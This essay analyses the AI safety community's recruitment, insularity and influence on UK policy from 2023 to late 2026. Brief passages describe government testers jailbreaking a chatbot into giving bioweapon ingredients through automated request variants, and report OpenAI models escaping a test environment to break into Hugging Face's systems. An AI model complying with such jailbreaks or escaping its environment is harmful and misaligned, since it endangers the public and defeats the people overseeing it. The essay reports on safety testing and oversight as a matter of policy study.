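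Career advice recruits and connects members most directly. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, ranks problems by how important they are, how much progress is possible and how few people work on them. A student who accepts its ranking of AI risk can use the same website to find jobs at AI companies and, as Ahmed noticed, in the British government. On the forums, she learns which arguments members respect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this process on LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. A newcomer posts on LessWrong and can join the Alignment Forum once its members trust her work, but a professional job in the field isn't enough to get in.

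*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described forecasts of future capabilities as a common feature of AI safety research. These forecasts express a shared worry as a date or a probability. An official can put a probability into a briefing more easily than a philosophical argument. Forecasts also help recruit people, because someone who expects human-level AI within a few years has a reason to change career now instead of finishing a doctorate. But forecasters who read the same forums tend to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

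Research papers put beliefs in a form that officials can cite. Many appear first as preprints or forum posts, and members discuss them within days. A newcomer who writes a good reply may get comments, a co-author or a job. Because papers spread so quickly, a claim can reach a policy briefing as "research" before anyone outside the community has checked it.

In a prize competition, a sponsor sets a question and pays for the best answers. Competitions suit people with no credentials or contacts, because winning gives them some of both. Entrants usually have to accept the premise of the question, at least while they write. For example, a competition on how to regulate superhuman AI will produce proposals for regulating it and few arguments that such AI isn't coming.

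A study of such practices can establish that members share reading lists, career routes and ideas about what counts as evidence, which helps explain why advice from separate organisations sounds alike. These shared habits are much weaker evidence that members influence policy. Ahmed and her colleagues observe that members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and conclude that this ensures their continued input into the global debate. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and describes the culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking. However, having input means only that members have access, and showing that they influenced particular decisions would require process tracing.

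Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, faced a similar difficulty. He took a section on safeguarding against AI risks, in an AI policy roadmap published by a bipartisan group of US senators, as a sign of the community's political relevance, but the senators could have written it after listening to people outside the community.

Starting with the FTX fund's grantees probably affected the findings too. Effective altruists ran the fund, so the study was likely to find ties to effective altruism. The researchers also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, which makes it hard to tell which habits are unique to AI safety. Physicists, for example, also have preprints, canonical books and supervisors who find jobs for their students.

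### From a reading group to a first grant

A typical path into the field begins at a university group, where students discuss books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Joining requires little of students, and they can stop coming at any time.

Newcomers who want to learn more take a short course with set readings and group discussions. They pick up the field's vocabulary, and the organisers can see who does the reading.

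The next step is a mentored fellowship. One of the best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones. According to Transformer, applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Ideally, a fellow leaves with a paper and a mentor who will vouch for her.

She may then take a desk in a shared office, such as the London Initiative for Safe AI, where she has lunch with people who are hiring and people who know what funders want. Her first grant might pay for several months of independent work. Funders have only a short record to judge, so her mentor's opinion is likely to count for a lot. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

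Every step also tends to filter out people who disagree. A student who finds the arguments unconvincing is less likely to apply for the course, and a fellow who rejects her mentor's approach is less likely to get a strong reference. The remaining members will therefore agree with each other more than the original reading group did, even if nobody changed anyone's mind. Officials who hear the same view from many of them should be careful about treating it as many independent judgements.

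There is little data on the outcomes of these programmes. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference page, reports that 37 per cent of participants went on to work full-time in AI safety. It cites an analysis of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. The figure is second-hand, and BlueDot seems to have collected it on its own participants.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the course's effect, because people who sign up for a course on AI safety are already interested in it. If 20 out of every 100 participants would have entered the field anyway, the course accounts for only 17 of the 37 who did. A better test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The same problem affects the page's estimate that a career change costs a programme between $5,000 and $40,000. If the estimate counts all 37 careers when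 the programme caused only 17, the true range is about $11,000 to $87,000.

Some graduates of other fellowships go to work in Congress, where the question of who pays them has become controversial in its own right.

### What a well-known scientist adds

A new organisation with good ideas but no reputation has trouble getting people to listen. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". An established scientist can give such an organisation some credibility by associating with it.

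The easiest way to take part is to sign a public statement. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark in the promotion of safe AI. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, led to a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and other groups followed with more than a dozen sets of their own. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a letter asking AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, which received over 30,000 signatures.

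Famous names on a letter show a minister that the concern has spread beyond the fringe, but they are weak evidence for any particular clause, because people sign the same letter for different reasons. Further letters with largely the same signatories add little.

Scientists who join an organisation's board share legal responsibility for how it uses its money, which may reassure funders. They can also bring in students. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, founded CHAI at Berkeley in 2016, and a university centre like this can offer doctoral students a supervisor, a degree and publications on AI safety. Supervisors seem scarcer than recruits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academia was "not hurting for students" who want to work on safety.

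A researcher's credibility with ministers matters most for policy. A minister who cannot judge a technical argument can at least find out whether the person making it is a serious scientist. *Activism by the AI Community* reports that AI researchers and their allies contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. It also notes that Margrethe Vestager, then an EU commissioner, strongly indicated that the coming EU regulation would build on their guidelines for trustworthy AI. Vestager's statement is better evidence of influence than the number of strategies, because it came from a decision-maker before the law existed, though politicians sometimes credit experts for things they already wanted to do.

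A sponsor brings her own priorities as well as her name. In *Whose Safety?*, a critique of the field, Silva and Oduro (2026) recall that neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. A minister who learns about AI from Hinton will probably also learn his ranking of these threats.

A sponsor's contribution is hard to measure because scientists are more likely to support organisations that already have capable founders and good prospects. Comparing organisations with and without famous supporters would therefore exaggerate the supporters' effect. Some scientists, like Yoshua Bengio, go on to found their own organisations.

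### Maps of safety and ethics research

Most people who study present harms from AI, such as discrimination, call their field AI ethics. If they rarely work with AI safety researchers, a government that consults only one group will get a partial account of the risks.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the separation between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They limited the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

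| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within the same field | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

Roytburg and Miller got the last two chance figures by keeping every tie and shuffling the safety and ethics labels. The 51 per cent is calculated from their published percentages, on the assumption that authors choose partners without regard to field.

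The first row shows a clear preference for one's own field. The second shows a real but smaller gap, with about a fifth fewer connected pairs than chance would produce. The third is much less remarkable than its 58 per cent makes it look, because a few prolific authors hold together almost any co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as extremely fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 per cent fell to zero. The same happened in their randomised networks, so this is weak evidence that the links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

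A larger problem with the headline figure is that 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51 per cent) were "mixed", meaning their papers matched keywords from both fields. The percentages for safety authors (73.5), ethics authors (68.2) and the whole network (83.1) are consistent only if every tie counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, so the calculation must either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. Some of them may have used only a word or two from the other field, but many could be the bridges that the study was meant to find.

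In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. They used software to group 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers by topic, based on their titles and abstracts, then coded the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics researchers had mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers had tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

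The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences. There was no equivalent conference devoted to safety, so the safety papers came from an earlier dataset, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. This difference in sources may explain part of the contrast, since researchers at a company laboratory would probably write differently from those at an academic conference, even about the same problem.

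Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human participants, which may partly explain why the separation persists. Most respondents came through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, so the wider field may be more divided than the sample.

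Specialists generally write with others in their own specialty, but none of these studies compares the gap with those between other specialties, such as computer vision and machine-learning theory. Co-authorship also doesn't capture citations, conversations or joint advice to a government, for example through an advisory committee.

### The charge of insularity

Critics argue that the field trains, funds, hires and reviews its own people, so it seldom hears from anyone who might show that it is wrong. Transformer gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's AI institute. Transformer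 disclosed that its own main funder was Coefficient Giving.

Close ties don't prove that the research is bad, and Transformer's sources thought people generally handled the conflicts of interest in good faith. A lack of outside checks where there should be some would be better evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result, though nine discussed their limitations substantively. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

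Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with the conferences where others published them. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided such venues. They told him that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

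Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in face recognition, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the problem to the movement's ideas. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) they group seven overlapping ideologies under an acronym:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will abruptly transform the world
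- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading into space
- rationalism, here the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority

As Silva and Oduro summarise the argument, prominent AI safety thinkers and organisations belong to this bundle, which took its conception of intelligence from the eugenics movement. Its adherents promise a utopia through superhuman AI and warn of extinction if the project goes wrong. Since either outcome would affect all of humanity, harm to a particular group looks minor by comparison. Fear of extinction does not stop adherents from building the technology, and can give them a reason to build it first.

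This argument could explain why some funders and researchers rank the risk of extinction above discrimination, but it cannot show that the ranking is mistaken, because a belief with disreputable origins may still be true. The fear of losing control of machines also has other origins. *Contesting AI Safety* quotes such a warning from a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, written decades before LessWrong or effective altruism existed.

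A movement's history also does not establish what its present members believe. Ahmed, who is openly critical of the field, found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise consider it an oversimplification to say that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism. Surveying staff at the main organisations about their views would test Gebru and Torres's claim better than further tracing the movement's history.

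Their article and the study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday. The issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argued in *Introduction for the special issue* that a small group of industrialists constrains what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. The article and the study share a venue and a similar outlook, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

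Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, close to the earlier count of three machine-learning conferences. Defenders of the field can cite this growth, since thousands of safety papers have now passed reviewers whom the community didn't choose, although those reviewers are mostly machine-learning specialists. In the same data, 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

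Silva and Oduro also report that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. That figure is harder to interpret because they gave each paper a single label and put discrimination under ethics, so they would almost certainly have labeled a paper mainly about racial bias as ethics rather than safety.

AI safety researchers also disagree with each other a good deal. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided". Another group of researchers, who take the risk of deceptive AI seriously, warned that colleagues studying it might be repeating the mistakes of the scientists who thought they had taught apes language. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, asked about the community's biggest mistakes and told participants not to defer to other people's opinions. But it also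 asked which work would reduce existential risk the most, which assumes the risk exists. Researchers in the field often argue about what to do, while outside critics dispute whether they have chosen the right problem.

There are good reasons to do some of this work outside universities. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, far beyond an academic budget. Companies have the computing power, but a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. A nonprofit can partly avoid both problems. It can also publish faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

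The need for speed justifies posting a preprint before peer review. It is a weaker excuse for never seeking review, since a nonprofit can publish its result first and then pay a sceptical outsider to try to replicate it over the following months. If the replication found an error, the nonprofit could send the correction to any minister who had received the original result.

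## The United Kingdom: from university institutes to a government laboratory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, eighteen years before the British government had its own AI safety body. In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Both institutes studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI.

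### From Oxford and Cambridge to London

GovAI left FHI in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. The move probably saved GovAI, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed FHI in April 2024. By the time ministers became interested in AI risk, the freeze had already shrunk FHI, and many of its former staff were working elsewhere.

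Several other groups settled in London. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, recruited Jess Whittlestone from Cambridge for its AI policy work. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton, 2026) describes a growing cluster that includes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Several of the British groups share donors. Open Philanthropy supported both GovAI and the London Initiative for Safe AI, while Tallinn helped to start CSER and also backs ControlAI, a group that lobbies British parliamentarians, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

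London also had DeepMind, which started there in 2010 and stayed after Google bought it in 2014. Petropoulos (2023), in *The challenge of AI*, argued that this made the city a political and technological capital, and so a good place for rival developers to cooperate on safety. People moved between DeepMind, the nonprofits and the government. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, went to DeepMind in 2021. The government's institute later hired staff from DeepMind, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, whose author holds a Google Public Policy Fellowship. So an official who consulted a company and a nonprofit might be hearing from former colleagues.

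For years this expertise had little effect on policy. In 2018, when FHI was thirteen years old, a House of Lords committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, found that politicians at the time worried mainly about bias and other present harms. The government's 2021 AI strategy discussed catastrophic risk only in a section near the end. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote for GovAI, so they had an interest in how this history was told, but the documents they quote are public.

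### 2023, step by step

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became Prime Minister. In March 2023 his government published a white paper on AI regulation, in which ministers accepted that large general-purpose models might need attention but said it was too early to regulate them.

Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Ian Hogarth, a London technology investor, both signed it. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Ministers kept to the white paper. That spring they also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, money that later paid for a safety institute. It was originally meant mainly to build up British AI capability and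 spread its use, though ministers promised that the models would be safe and reliable.

ChatGPT's popularity explains why AI came to the Prime Minister's attention that spring, but not how he responded. Officials in Brussels saw the same product and added rules on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, while Sunak's government chose to test models without changing the law. Domestic factors must therefore have shaped the British response.

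In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

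The meeting almost certainly came before the statement, which was published late in the month, so the statement can hardly have prompted it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, traces the government's institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the executives telling him that the pace of development surprised even them. His account is good evidence of company influence because he made the decision. But he gave the interview three years later, and the account makes everyone involved look good.

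The executives also signed the statement, which shows that their advice overlapped with what nonprofits were saying. If Sunak's officials had briefed him on catastrophic risk before the meeting, the executives may have confirmed an idea he first got elsewhere. The dated briefing papers would help to settle this. In 2018, the Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019.

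In June, Sunak announced the summit, turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge of it. He said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". His ambition is a strong alternative explanation for the summit. Britain had left the EU and couldn't match the American, Chinese or European markets, but it could still host an international meeting. Any prime minister looking for a global role might have held one without advice from a nonprofit.

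The prime minister's ambition explains Hogarth's appointment less well, because a prime minister who only wanted publicity could have picked someone less worried about AI. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". He was an investor and didn't work for a nonprofit, but he brought the safety community's concerns to a team that already had £100 million to spend.

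The government also began to use the community's vocabulary. That summer GovAI's Markus Anderljung and many co-authors proposed "frontier AI regulation", which would apply only to the few most powerful models and leave most companies alone. The co-authors included Whittlestone of CLTR and a researcher from CSER, as well as Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI and later joined the British institute. Ministers soon renamed their team the Frontier AI Taskforce. They could have taken the word "frontier" from these researchers or from four large AI companies, which named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum that same summer.

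In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The nonprofits and the companies both wanted governments to test models. Many of the nonprofits also wanted binding rules, which Sunak held off on.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. Conservative critics of China had opposed inviting it, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. The 29 signatories of the declaration, including China, the US and the EU, singled out frontier AI as a risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing, and the participants commissioned a regular scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio came to chair.

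At the same time, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, told CEPA that it succeeded because it had early political will, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. Of these, the safety community could supply only staff in quantity. The Prime Minister controlled the rest, so it is hard to credit the community with the institute's existence. The community more plausibly influences what the institute does, because few people already knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, and many of them came from the community or from AI companies.

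### Critics of the summit and its advisers

Some critics thought the summit's organisers had focused on the wrong dangers. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, listed harms that AI systems had already caused, such as benefits wrongly denied and asylum claims refused after testimony was mistranslated. It complained that the organisers had neglected these in favour of an existential threat hundreds of years away. The complaint about priorities is fair, but the timescale is wrong. The declaration dealt with cyber and biological risks from systems that companies were already building, and many of those who warned of extinction expected superhuman AI within decades or sooner.

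Others objected to frontier regulation itself because it could concentrate power and direct attention to speculative national security risks. The concern about power is also relevant to the advisers' motives, because a government that regulates only the most powerful models and relies on their makers for advice may end up with rules that suit those companies.

Hogarth had the clearest conflict of interest, because he was an early investor in Anthropic and now led the body that would test its models. According to The Star, he sold his stake after joining the government. He called this an "expensive" choice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by mid-2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. The sale removed his financial reason to favour Anthropic, but not a shared outlook or old friendships. Critics of the field worry about these at least as much,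 and they are harder for an outsider to check than a share sale.

### What the institute does

The institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money. Its testers try to make AI models do dangerous things. The Star describes one session in which four testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations of the request until it complied. When testers find a weakness like this, the institute tells the company that made the model, which tries to fix it and reports back.

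This gives the institute influence that outsiders can measure more easily than its influence on ministers. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Without the institute, OpenAI would have released the model with whichever of these weaknesses its own testers and other outside evaluators had missed. How many they would have missed is unknown, but OpenAI could work it out from its records.

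In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safeguards, up from minutes for an earlier generation of models. Some of that improvement presumably came from the companies' own work. The department added that the institute's report wasn't meant to recommend policies.

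The government renamed the institute in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name, a team on criminal misuse, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Ritchie and colleagues agree that its basic aims stayed the same and suggest that ministers may have wanted to match the language of the new Trump administration.

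In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa sees a much sharper turn. She notes that the institute dropped references to "societal impacts" and unequal outcomes from its public material, and that Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit that month. In her view, both countries' institutes now study only security risks.

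Both accounts are partly right. The institute did narrow its remit, and researchers who study discrimination lost a possible ally in government. But Kyle also said, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. People concerned with extinction worry mainly about this, so the part of AI safety closest to the British nonprofits survived the name change.

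In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) treats this access as a sign of trust and a source of national leverage. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, which may have influenced that interpretation, but the access itself is not in dispute.

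Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, however. Companies also don't tell the institute how they train their leading models. A law could require them to provide both access and this information.

### The promised law

Labour criticised Sunak for failing to follow the summit with legislation. Kyle, then shadow technology minister, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules for powerful general-purpose models, but said it was too early to introduce them. CLTR replied that moving slowly also carried considerable risks. It had expertise, access and a clear position, but ministers did not follow its advice.

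Labour then promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The wording is close to the previous summer's argument for frontier regulation. It may be the best textual evidence of nonprofit influence on British party policy, although OpenAI and DeepMind staff had helped to write that argument. After winning the election in July, Keir Starmer's government repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, but did not introduce a bill.

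Kyle, now the minister responsible, said that some technology companies were outspending the British state on innovation and that dealing with them required "statecraft". Ritchie and colleagues think that ministers may have feared losing American investment. The government had also promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and was relying on AI to help. It asked Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, to write a plan for using AI in the economy and public services. Starmer said Britain would test AI "long before we regulate".

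*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a Labour supporter for LabourList, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. By March 2026 ministers were talking more about sovereignty than safety, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices about important technologies. Narayan said in March that the institute needed no further statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong.

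Some nonprofits adapted to the change. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone advised colleagues to look for policies that would both reduce AI risk and serve another of ministers' goals, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. She also wanted them to draft regulation that had no chance of being adopted at the time, so that it would be ready after an incident. Her advice resembles Kingdon's account of how proposals survive until a policy window opens.

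### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

British AI safety groups had mostly supplied research and staff. Based on conversations with about 30 people working in AI safety, mainly in the UK, BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* concluded that the field did too little to reach the public. ControlAI is the main exception. In December 2024 it began writing to parliamentarians it didn't know, asking them to meet and then to sign a statement. The statement warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

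*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza, reports that the campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. The post calls this one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns its authors found in recent British politics. They declare a conflict of interest, because some ControlAI staff founded the group they belong to.

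The comparison looks less impressive for MPs alone, who decide most legislation. The rates below follow from the post's figures, assuming half of the 93 Westminster signatories are MPs.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Length | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask (2005) | A climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
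| ControlAI (2024) | Regulation of the most powerful AI | about 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Opposition to net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. Few voters had heard of superintelligence, so it had less to build on than either campaign. The Big Ask's signatures were on a motion that commits an MP to very little. ControlAI's three people recruited 35 MPs a year, which is still a good result.

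The post also gives a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent for politicians who did not support the cause before their meeting. At that rate, all 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories must have signed by another route, and emails from the public explain only 5 to 10 of those signatures, so perhaps a third of the signatories needed little persuading. Experiments can better test whether a briefing changes a legislator's mind.

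Most of these signatories cannot introduce government policy. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists among them Viscount Camrose, who was a minister for AI under Sunak. Sunak's government decided not to legislate.

Companies concentrated on ministers. By lgonza's count, the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups together. Ministers have good reasons to meet large employers, but if they heard a case for a frontier AI law in those meetings, it seldom came from a nonprofit.

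ControlAI's effect on parliamentary business is easier to document than its effect on the government. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs supported it, including former science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government did not endorse it.

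In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Interest in the proposal grew, and in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords. That month Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI altogether. The bill defines such a system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or evade the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little progress without government support. Its second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

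Process tracing gives a fairly clear answer here. The shutdown proposal existed four months before the Hugging Face attack, so ControlAI didn't invent it in response. The attack made other politicians interested. ControlAI probably determined which proposal was available to them when they started looking, because otherwise they would have had to write one themselves.

### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign, welcomed the appointment in an interview with Kamal Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). She hoped the government would formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

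The government rejected the shutdown power in September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop others from building or misusing them abroad. Both points are true, but the amendment was meant to stop an emergency in Britain, which a domestic power might do.

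In October the government made some concessions to its critics. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

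Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new government clause in the bill much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If the clause became law and ministers used it that way, it would come close to the compulsory access that the institute lacks. ControlAI, the peers who proposed amendments, and the Hugging Face attack may all have contributed to such a concession. Drafts of the clause from before September would show whether officials were already planning it.

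The largest change came on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself with little human involvement. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind two days earlier.

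10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact's four aims are that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI benefits the public. The institute is to publish details of proposed standards. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he announced no law to compel them. The bill he promised to pass covers the cybersecurity of essential services, and Parliament had not passed it by the start of December.

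In 2023, too, a prime minister consulted the heads of leading AI companies, warned of losing control and planned a summit. This time, scientists inside the government supplied the warning. Their letter is unusually strong evidence of influence, because Burnham repeated its conclusion in public and named its source. But only days before, a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI had assisted had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. In The Week's round-up of press comment, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, one writer thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham truly concerned. Without the attack, ministers might have ignored the letter.

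### Why an institute was easier to get than a law

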